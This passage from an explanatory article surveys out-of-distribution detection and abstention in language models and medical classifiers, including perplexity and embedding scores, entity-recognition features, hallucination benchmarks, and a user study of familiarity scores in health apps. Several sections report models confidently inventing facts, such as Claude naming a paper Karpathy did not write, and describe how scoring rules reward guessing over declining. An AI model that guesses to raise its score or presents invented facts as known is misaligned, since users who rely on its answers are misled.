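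A developer who combines scores still needs to know something about the unfamiliar inputs. *SCOD* (2024) proves that, in general, no algorithm can learn the best combination from familiar data alone, which is similar to Fang and colleagues' result for OOD detection. It proposes learning from familiar examples together with an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, which a developer could perhaps collect from an app's uploads. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) offers one method that needs only familiar data and another that also uses a sample of unfamiliar inputs. As with the violins and violas, the best combination also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how serious each kind of error is.

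A combined score also makes the warning harder to word because it doesn't distinguish a user who should retake a blurred photograph from one who has a clear photograph of an ambiguous mole and should see a doctor. Separate scores may not solve this problem either. Jaeger and colleagues tested one measure meant to detect ambiguous inputs and another meant to detect when the model lacks knowledge, and the second was no better than the first at detecting failures under distribution shift.

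## Language models, where unfamiliar and unknown come apart

The developers of a skin app can list the photographs that trained its classifier and the labels it can give. It is harder to define which inputs are familiar to a large language model. The model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its training text covers a very wide range of human writing. Most questions that users type don't appear word for word in that text, but nearly every phrase in them is familiar.

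A question is unfamiliar if it is unlike the training text, and unknown if the model can't answer it correctly. For an image classifier, a picture of something that isn't on its list of labels is both unfamiliar and unknown. A language model has no such list, and it can solve a problem that nobody has published or get a fact wrong about a person whose name appears throughout its training text.

### Why the training distribution has no clear edge

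In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain why it is hard to tell what is out of distribution for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These models learn from pictures and text on the open web, so they have no fixed set of classes that a new object could fall outside. Most developers don't release the training data, so outsiders can't check what it left out. Collecting very rare objects doesn't solve this either, since a rare object may still be somewhere in the data.

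Lin and colleagues therefore count an object as OOD if models have probably learned it poorly, such as a minor item at the edge of a scene or a common object in an odd shape. They find these cases with other models that score how well a description fits a picture. The ten vision-language models they tested did notably worse on these cases, even though the objects belong to common categories. They report that the cases hardly overlap with the training data of open models. But the selection also favours objects that models find hard, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that unfamiliarity itself causes errors.

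Text-only models have the same problem. In the usual OOD experiment, researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on another, so they know which inputs are unfamiliar. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) point out that language models cost too much to retrain for each experiment. A model can also answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

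Researchers instead measure possible proxies for unfamiliarity. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a text. Embedding distance measures how far the model's internal representation of a text is from those of its training examples. A newer approach is to look for signals inside the model that it recognises a name.

### Perplexity and embedding distance

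For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the perplexity of the answer is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at every step. A stock phrase whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.11. High perplexity is the counterpart of low softmax confidence in a classifier.

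In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether perplexity could detect unfamiliar documents. They used two models that were far more specialised than today's chatbots. One summarised news articles after training on BBC stories, and the other translated English into French. When the summarisation model was given CNN and Daily Mail articles, the perplexity of its summaries distinguished them from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.424. This is below the 0.5 expected by chance, because perplexity was more often higher for the BBC articles. For the translation model, the AUROC ranged from 0.34 on texts about information technology to 0.66 on the Koran.

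Perplexity measures how predictable the output is, and predictable text can come from any source. Generative image models similarly give high likelihood to plain pictures of anything. On CNN articles, the summariser often produced "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. Stock sentences like this are usually easy to predict, so they may well have low perplexity and be classed as safe.

Embedding distance worked much better. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses internally to represent a token. Ren and colleagues averaged the embeddings across each summary and measured the Mahalanobis distance from this average to those of the training summaries. They then subtracted the average's distance to summaries of general web pages, so a summary scored as novel only if it was more like the web in general than like BBC news.

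| Unfamiliar documents | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Forum conversations | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 |

The translation model shows why a missed detection can be harmless. None of the scores flagged legal texts as unfamiliar, and the same distance reached only 0.36 on them. But these texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them well.

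Ren and colleagues also tested how well the scores predicted quality. Paid raters used a scale from 1 to 5 to grade summaries of 100 documents from each of four collections. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between each score and the grades, with the sign set so that higher is better. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.3 means the score puts 65% of pairs in the right order.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four collections |
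|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Embedding distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The combined score is the sum of a document's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. A document with higher perplexity than 40% of the others and a greater distance than 90% of them scores 130. Among BBC articles, distance barely predicts quality. It helps when the data also includes chats and Reddit stories, because the model summarises those badly and they can be identified by their distance. In translation, perplexity alone predicted quality better than distance alone (0.286 against 0.195), and the combination again did best (0.361).

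When the system used the combined score to decide which summaries to withhold, it withheld those of Reddit stories and chats first. It kept nearly all the summaries of CNN articles until it was withholding 30% of its output, although a perfect detector of unfamiliar publishers would have rejected all of them.

Detection has improved since then. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, point out that averaging a text's token embeddings can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. If a familiar text has tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and an unfamiliar one has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both average to (0, 0). Their method learns which tokens to weight more heavily. For a summariser trained on BBC articles, it reduced the average FPR95 over four collections to 4.7%, from 27.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 63.2% for perplexity. On translation,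 FPR95 fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%. They suggest that the system could tell users it can't produce an output for a flagged input. Like most OOD benchmarks, however, theirs doesn't measure how many of those outputs would have been bad.

### Borrowing OOD methods to catch wrong answers

Chatbot users mostly need to know whether an answer is false. Researchers call a confident but false statement a hallucination, and some now use OOD detection methods to look for hallucinations. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of each token as a classification whose labels are all the tokens the model could write next. They count any incorrect response as a hallucination.

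Their best method measures how close the model came to writing a different token. Let $z$ be the features just before the output, $\hat{c}$ the top-ranked token and $c$ an alternative. Each token has a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, which turn the features into its logit. The distance to the point where the alternative would win is approximately

$$D(z,c) = \frac{\left|(w_{\hat{c}}-w_c)^{\top}z + (b_{\hat{c}}-b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}}-w_c\rVert}$$

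The numerator is the gap between the two logits. If the logits are 10 and 7 and the weight vectors are 1.5 apart, the distance is 3 / 1.5 = 2. The method rescales these distances by the length of the feature vector, then averages them over the most likely alternatives and then over the whole answer. It treats a short average distance as a warning sign.

The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right answers by Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The tasks are commonsense questions (CSQA), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and algebra questions (AQuA). Semantic entropy, one of the baselines, samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups.

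| Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Semantic entropy (three samples) | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 |
| Highest token probability | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.660 |
| Distance to alternative tokens | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |

The improvement over perplexity is consistent and also appeared with Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from another family, but it is modest in practice. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that raises false alarms on 5% of right answers would catch about 26% of wrong answers on GSM8K, compared with 18% for perplexity. According to the paper, the advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where an answer may be only a few tokens long.

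This method's scores evidently work by measuring indecision between tokens and have little to do with unfamiliarity. Many OOD detectors need the average features of the training data, which are impractical to compute for a language model. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replaced that average with the point where the model is most undecided between tokens, which is zero for this Llama model. In a related score, the substitute gave an AUROC of 0.661 on CSQA, while an average measured on the CSQA training questions gave 0.628, slightly worse than perplexity.

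Li, Magesh and Veeravalli borrow the statistics of OOD detection and also change its target. Their reference set consists of prompts that the model answers correctly, where an ordinary detector would use training data. For each of several scores, they compute the share of reference prompts that look at least as suspicious as the new one:

$$q = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reference scores} \ge \text{new score}\}}{1 + \#\{\text{reference prompts}\}}$$

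If 9 of 999 reference prompts score as high, $q$ is 0.01. With three scores and a 10% limit on false alarms, the test raises a flag if the smallest $q$ is below about 0.018, the second smallest is below 0.036 or the largest is below 0.055. A large enough reference set keeps false alarms under the limit with high probability if future prompts resemble those in the set. This doesn't limit how many wrong answers get through.

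### How recognising a name can lead to an invented fact

Language models contain something closer to a true familiarity detector, though it responds to names rather than whole questions. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

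They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men". It was also active more often on songs released after the models' training data ended.

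Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect answers by changing the features' strength while the chat version of the smallest model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time, and removing its influence from the network made the model decline much less often. The model normally refused to give facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented some when they strengthened the "known" feature. They found that the "unknown" feature weakens the parts of the network that attend to the name and retrieve facts about it. The effects were smaller in two larger models.

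Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models:

1. A set of features that leads the model to reply that it lacks the information is active by default.
2. A name that the model recognises, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features.
3. Those features suppress the default refusal, and the model answers.

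The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar to the model, so it refuses to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

The same error happens without any interference when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition, which was plausible for someone in his field but wasn't his. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's, and this switched off the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer.

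Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. The account still explains why a familiarity signal can fail in this way. The signal depends on the name, but a correct answer requires one particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues' definition also allows a model to lack facts about a player who counts as known, since the model only has to get two facts right and may have the rest wrong.

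A signal tied to the whole question should do better. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in an earlier Gemma chat model, using only questions the model had tried to answer. One feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. An app could use a feature like this to trigger a warning about uncertainty, but the warning would not indicate whether the question was new.

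### Unpublished problems with correct answers

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, give a strong example of a model answering unfamiliar questions correctly. They collected 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers, as far as they knew, were not publicly available. Each problem would typically take a world expert about a day or less and has a numerical answer that is hard to guess. They ran five AI agents (language models with tools such as a programming environment) on the problems, once with web search and once without.

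| Agent's model | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

GPT-6 Astra's score first looked lower, but the physicists found that the model had correctly solved some problems where their own solutions were wrong. The only problem it still failed was one that no agent solved.

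If a detector had correctly flagged all 50 problems as new, 49 of its warnings would have appeared beside correct answers from GPT-6 Astra. With GLM 5.3, 29 of the 50 warnings would have appeared beside wrong answers. As with image classifiers, how well a novelty flag predicts a wrong answer depends on the model answering. Abstaining also led to errors here, since two of the problems GPT-6 Astra missed without web search were solvable problems it had rejected as impossible.

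The problems are only partly new. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the published answer no longer applied. The methods already exist in the literature, and Chandra and colleagues conclude from the models' scores without web search that the models have memorised large parts of it. Some contributors had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, so some answers could have leaked. A model can solve an unfamiliar question of this kind by adapting familiar material.

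The same design shows that models can make mistakes when familiar material doesn't quite fit the question. One problem concerns a black hole-like object in four dimensions, and a published paper had solved the five-dimensional version. With web search available, the Gemini and GLM agents used the paper's formulas without adapting them and got the wrong answer. In another problem, the prompt specified the starting data, but Claude Opus 5.5 used the data from a related paper it had found. It didn't make this mistake without web access.

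In these cases, the resemblance to known work led to the error. A score that measured closeness to existing text would have rated the questions as familiar. There are few examples, though, and each agent attempted each problem only once per condition. The benchmark also doesn't include the original versions of the problems, so it can't measure how often an altered question misleads a model that would have answered the original correctly.

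### Ordinary questions with guessed answers

The opposite failure is common on questions that look ordinary. *AA-Omniscience*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI system generated the 6,000 questions in the original version from academic and industry sources. The test records whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the fact.

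The measure is a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version introduced in October 2026, defines as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy in the test, answering 79% of questions correctly, and its net score was 67. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, as the company's description implies, the model answered 12% of questions incorrectly and gave partial answers or refusals to the other 9%. Despite having the highest accuracy, it would then have a hallucination rate of about 57% (12/21).

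Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting. Evidently, a model can be good at working out new answers without being equally good at noticing when it lacks a fact.

Some models decline far more reliably. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had rates of 4%, the lowest in the test, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. These results show that developers can train or configure a model to abstain without attaching a separate novelty detector. A model doesn't need much knowledge to achieve a low rate, though, since one that declined every question would score 0%.

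Overall accuracy has also improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. A user who checks a few answers and finds them correct therefore has less reason to expect the next one to be invented.

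### Facts that appear only once

One kind of unfamiliarity does predict errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. They proved that if a language model has completed only its first stage of training and its probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

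The proof uses a method, dating back to Alan Turing, for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one mention is removed at random, there is a one in five chance that the remaining text doesn't give that birthday. By the same reasoning, about a fifth of new birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model can only guess at those, and a guess is right about once in 365 times.

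The bound applies to models that answer, so a model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then gains 0.1 points on average. With a net score like that of AA-Omniscience, which subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average. Guessing then raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above one half.

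Perplexity may be better at detecting unknown birthdays than it was at detecting unfamiliar publishers. A calibrated model that has not learned a person's birthday should spread its probability over the whole year. If it writes the month as one token and the day as another, the perplexity of the date is about 19, the square root of 365. For a date the model has learned, with a probability of 0.95 for each token, the perplexity is about 1.05. Perplexity can separate these cases because it measures the model's confidence in one specific fact, but it stops working if later training makes the model assign high probability to its guesses.

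The wording of a question doesn't show how rare the fact is. "When was she born?" reads the same for a head of state and for someone with a single obituary. Whether the model recognizes the name is a partial clue, because people whose names appear rarely usually have few recorded facts, but it fails for obscure facts about famous people. A warning triggered by unfamiliar names would appear for questions about Michael Batkin, which the model already declines to answer, but not when the model credits Karpathy with someone else's paper.

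## Health-screening apps that show users a familiarity score

Park and colleagues tested detectors on three health models and then showed people a detector's output. Their best detector rejected every face photograph they gave the skin model. It rejected only about one in ten lesion photographs from another collection, although the model gets a quarter of that collection wrong.

### Three models and three detectors

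Besides the skin model, one model classifies recordings of lung sounds, and another checks motion-sensor readings for signs of Parkinson's disease, such as tremor.

For each model, Park and colleagues gathered unfamiliar inputs, some unrelated to the task and others the right kind of data but from a different source. They scored all of them with Mahalanobis distance, GRAM and the energy score. The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that each detector rejected, averaged over five runs, when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar inputs.

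| Model | Unfamiliar inputs | Mahalanobis distance | GRAM | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Faces | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | CIFAR-10 photographs | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Skin lesions | Lesions from another collection | 10% | 26% | 14% |
| Lung sounds | General sounds (AudioSet) | 98% | 97% | 8% |
| Lung sounds | Lung sounds from another stethoscope | 46% | 42% | 7% |
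| Parkinson's | General movement (MotionSense) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Parkinson's | General movement (mHealth) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Parkinson's | Parkinson's data from another source | 98% | 99% | 70% |

Mahalanobis distance and GRAM caught almost all the plainly irrelevant inputs. They missed more than half of the lesions and lung sounds from other sources, as image classifiers tend to do when unfamiliar inputs share the features they rely on. The second set of Parkinson's data also came from another source, but even the energy score rejected most of it, so a developer can't assume that the kind of data an app is meant for will always go undetected when it comes from a new source.

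The energy score rejected no faces, even though its AUROC on them was 0.80. A face typically scored as more novel than four in five familiar lesions, but the rejection threshold was higher than the scores of 95% of those lesions, and no face reached it. Park and colleagues added the energy score to trained models without retraining them, and they note that the version with retraining performs much better.

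GRAM ranked the lesions from the other collection better than Mahalanobis distance did, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.58. At the threshold, it still failed to flag three in four of them.

The misses on lesions and lung sounds matter because both models are less accurate on data from another source. The drop was far worse for lung sounds, where the model got only 2% of the recordings from the other stethoscope right. Guessing evenly among ten labels would get about 10% right, so the change of stethoscope evidently pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

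### Novelty displayed as confidence

The "confidence score" is a rescaled Mahalanobis distance, because the raw distance has no upper limit and would mean nothing to most users. Any input on the familiar side of the threshold scores at least 90 out of 100, so when the detector misses an unfamiliar input, the user sees a high score beside the diagnosis.

The next table applies this to an app that uses Mahalanobis distance. It gives the number of wrong answers as a range because that number depends on how many of the rejected inputs the model got wrong.

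| 100 inputs of this kind | Shown with a score of 90 or more | Wrong answers among those |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar lesions | 95 | 3 to 8 |
| Faces | 0 | 0 |
| Lesions from another collection | 90 | 16 to 26 |
| Lung sounds from another stethoscope | 54 | 52 to 54 |

For someone with the other stethoscope, a high familiarity score is almost worthless, because the chance that the answer is wrong is 98% before the score appears and still at least 96% after a high score.

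Users usually don't know whether their equipment is familiar to the model, and they might hope to learn this from the score. If half of an app's inputs come from the original source and half from another, a high score lowers the chance that a lung recording came from the other stethoscope from 50% to 36%. For lesion photographs, the chance that the image came from the other source falls from 50% to 49%. A high score does rule out a face, but users can see without the score whether they have photographed one.

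A simpler app that showed nothing unless it flagged a photograph would have a milder form of the same problem. Users who know the app checks its inputs may take the absence of a warning to mean their photograph has passed. Passing means very little for the lesions from the other collection, because nine in ten of them pass.

Calling the familiarity score a "confidence score" adds a second source of error. Someone who sees "melanoma" with a confidence score of 95 will probably think the diagnosis has a 95% chance of being right, but the number measures only how closely the photograph resembles the training data.

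Other medical software uses the word "confidence" differently. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, a paper on identifying tumours from chemical marks on DNA, describes classifiers that report a calibrated score as an indirect indicator of confidence. A "confidence" score may therefore measure either how sure the classifier is of its label or how familiar the input is, and a user who moves between two apps can't tell which.

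### The study of 192 participants

Park and colleagues then tested the display online with 192 people, using 24 scenarios. Participants first saw a description of a health model, including the condition it screens for, its possible results and its accuracy. They then saw an input and the model's result, with or without the confidence score. The inputs were skin photographs, lung recordings they could play, and motion data shown in a plot with an explanation. The skin photographs matched whether participants described their own skin as dark or light.

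The examples included familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with positive and negative diagnoses. Three models, two kinds of input, two diagnoses and two displays make 24 combinations, which would explain the number of scenarios. After each scenario, participants answered questions about how trustworthy the result seemed and how it would affect a medical decision. They also tried to pick out inputs that would get a high score, to test whether they had learned what the app could handle.

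The score moved people's answers in the intended direction, with an effect size of 0.475 for high scores and 0.317 for low ones. Park and colleagues conclude that the score helped participants rely only on high-scoring results when making a medical decision.

That description overstates the effects, which are moderate by the usual conventions. Although average answers shifted, many people may still have given weight to a result with a low score. The reassuring effect was also the larger one, which is more dangerous than the reverse in an app whose detector misses many unfamiliar inputs.

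The bigger gap is that the study didn't test decisions about near-OOD inputs that the detector had missed. Trusting high scores and doubting low ones is sensible if the scores are right. But with the other stethoscope, a participant who did this would put more trust in over half of the results, nearly all of them wrong, and less trust in the rest. Since high scores had the stronger effect, the display could well raise average trust in a set of answers that is 98% wrong. This is a projection from the study's two halves, because no participant faced that situation.

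The answers were also about hypothetical decisions. Participants weren't worried about a mole of their own, and the study didn't track whether they saw a doctor. Their answers therefore don't show whether a score would lead to better decisions. Comparing "confidence" with a more accurate label, such as "similarity to our training photographs", would have helped to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the word.

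The favourable reading is better supported for plainly irrelevant inputs, because the detectors find them and people respond to low scores in the right direction. How much this helps depends on the kind of data. Most people who upload a selfie to a skin app can see the mistake for themselves, but few could tell from a motion trace that the phone had recorded ordinary walking instead of a tremor test. Such a score may therefore be most useful in the Parkinson's app, where the detectors also did best.

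The score's limits also affect what users learn from it. Low scores for badly framed photographs may lead a user to take better ones. But if recordings from a stethoscope unlike those in the training data keep scoring above 90, the user learns to trust that stethoscope, whether or not the app works with it.

### Skin conditions missing from the training data

Roy and colleagues built the Google system for patients whose condition isn't on the app's list. The project also considered home users. In Conroy's (2022) *Ask a Techspert* interview, Abhijit Guha Roy described research and products, including DermAssist, meant to support both clinicians and the general public.

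Each rare condition used in training has its own label, alongside those of the 26 common ones. The novelty score is the total probability on those labels:

$$s(x) = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{rare}} p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05 to three common conditions and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 to three rare ones. The single most likely condition is a common one, but the rare ones add up to 0.60, so the system can flag the photograph without identifying which rare disease it shows. Training penalises the network both for predicting the wrong condition and for assigning too much total probability to the wrong group, common or rare.

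The best version, which missed 61% of the rare cases at the usual threshold, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.68 for Mahalanobis distance. Roy and colleagues also assigned penalties to wrong answers and abstentions, to approximate what each would mean for patients. A developer needs penalties like these to choose a threshold.

*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a detector that combines information from an image at several scales and trains on artificially generated unfamiliar examples. These additions reduced the share of unfamiliar cases missed from 86% to 74% on Skin40, a collection of skin-disease photographs, and from 65% to 56% on ISIC-4, another skin collection. The test sets differ from Google's, so the figures don't show which system is better, but in all three tests more than half of the unfamiliar cases would have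 reached the user without a flag.

Much work on skin classifiers still sets the problem aside. The official test set of the ISIC 2019 skin-lesion competition includes an "unknown" category for lesions outside the eight known ones. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* removed that category before testing because its classifier had no label for it, which cut the test set from 8,238 images to 6,191. The reported accuracy therefore leaves out about a quarter of the images, all of which the classifier would have gotten wrong.

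### Ink marks and phone photographs

Even when the disease is one the classifier covers, something else in the picture can mislead it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant from benign lesions using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then ran 40 out-of-distribution detectors on photographs that contained ink or colour charts.

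Most of the detectors detected these objects more easily when their colour was close to that of a skin lesion. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The classifier's accuracy dropped by 9 percentage points on pictures with black ink and by 20 on those with purple ink. Someone who circles a mole in black pen before photographing it could therefore make the diagnosis less reliable, with little chance of a warning.

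To rule out other differences in the red-ink photographs as the cause, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts in existing photographs, and the effect remained for most detectors. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright. Mahalanobis distance was then better at detecting bright squares added to the image than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, it became better at detecting dark squares.

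The proposed explanation is that features that respond to the ink's colour tend to lie in directions where familiar pictures already vary a lot, so a large change of colour may add little to the Mahalanobis distance. Removing the most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors. Varying the colours during training helped some detectors and made others worse.

Attempts to make a classifier cope with new cameras can also interfere with detection. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, examined skin networks that had learned to suppress differences between their main training collection and PAD-UFES-20, a set of phone photographs from Brazil. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of about 0.40, so it usually rated the phone photographs as more familiar than new pictures from the main collection. About 98% of the phone photographs passed at the usual threshold. On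 a display like Park and colleagues', they would typically get higher familiarity scores than pictures from the main collection.

The features still contained enough information for simple classifiers, which Tran trained on labelled examples from both collections, to tell the two apart with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.81. This is weak evidence about ordinary skin classifiers, because the features came from training designed to hide the difference. If that training also makes the diagnoses equally accurate on both collections, a detector that doesn't respond to the change of camera does no harm. Otherwise, the errors remain and users no longer get a warning.

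### Skin tone and the distribution of warnings

Skin datasets contain far more pictures of light skin than of dark skin, so one would expect detectors to flag people with dark skin more often, but the evidence for this is limited. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on magnified lesion photographs and tested detectors on two kinds of unfamiliar input: diseases left out of training, and pictures taken mostly with ordinary cameras and phones. The detectors identified these unfamiliar pictures more reliably when the skin was darker. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because the training data contained too few pictures of dark skin.

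This could benefit patients with dark skin by giving them more of the warnings they need. It could also mean that dark skin raises the novelty score regardless of what the picture shows, and that these patients would also get more false alarms on diseases the model handles well. Kim and colleagues divided only the unfamiliar pictures by skin tone, so their results don't show which is true.

Their measure of skin tone is also weak because it uses the brightness and yellowness of healthy skin in the photograph, so a dim picture of light skin can count as dark. *Enabling safe AI deployment*, a later paper by Bouzon, Magesk and colleagues, reports that a method of this kind correctly classified only 53% of photographs of lighter skin. Some of the apparent effect of skin tone may therefore be due to poor lighting.

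Roy and colleagues also broke down their results by skin type, but they had only 28 familiar cases and 18 unfamiliar ones for the two darkest types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. With a sample that small, an AUROC of 0.83 would have a margin of error of more than 0.1.

There is better evidence that the diagnoses themselves are less reliable on dark skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, compared results by skin tone in six studies. The diagnostic AUROC was 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. It was also lower in smartphone settings (0.81) than in specialist ones (0.90). More frequent warnings for users with dark skin could therefore be accurate, but those users would still get a worse service.

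Bouzon and colleagues built a guardrail that explicitly uses skin tone to decide when to flag a picture. It classifies a patch of healthy skin as types I to IV or types V and VI, and flags pictures in the darker group as outside the diagnostic model's scope. They point out that manufacturers now state such limits in user manuals, where operators can easily overlook them, especially if they have little technical support.

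The guardrail caught 37 of the 45 pictures of darker skin (82.2%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 87 others (5.7%). It also displays the reference pictures that most resemble the patient's skin, so that a clinician can check the decision. A flag with a stated reason is easier to act on than a low confidence score, because the user learns that retaking the photograph won't help. But most patients with darker skin would get no diagnosis from the app, and about one in six would get a diagnosis with no warning that the model's own developers consider it unsuitable for them.

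## Apartment buyers told what is unusual about a listing

The familiarity score in the health apps gives users a number without telling them what is odd about their input. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a warning that named the odd feature. Their participants were online workers, not apartment buyers. They estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with the help of a model's predictions, and their pay didn't depend on accuracy. The warning led them to follow the model less on two apartments that the model overpriced.

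### Bathrooms at $350,000 each

The model was a formula fitted to sales on the Upper West Side of Manhattan:

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

The model accounts for 82% of the variation in prices, but it ignores how many bedrooms an apartment has, so it gives a one-bedroom apartment full credit for bathrooms that nobody needs. One apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms sold for $649,000, while the model predicted $1,190,000.

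The warning appeared in the last of four experiments, with 800 participants. They practised on five apartments, seeing the model's prediction, giving their own estimate and then learning the sale price. They then estimated prices for five more ordinary apartments and, at the end, these three:

| Apartment | Model's prediction | Sale price |
|---|---|---|
| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 726 square feet | $1,516,000 | none (invented apartment) |
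| One bedroom, one bathroom, 788 square feet | $878,000 | $1,170,000 |
| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 350 square feet | $1,140,000 | none (invented apartment) |

The ordinary apartment always came between the two odd ones, whose order varied. About half of the participants saw how the formula produced each prediction, and the others saw only the prediction. About half of each group saw red text above the two odd apartments: "This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms." A second line asked them to take this into consideration.

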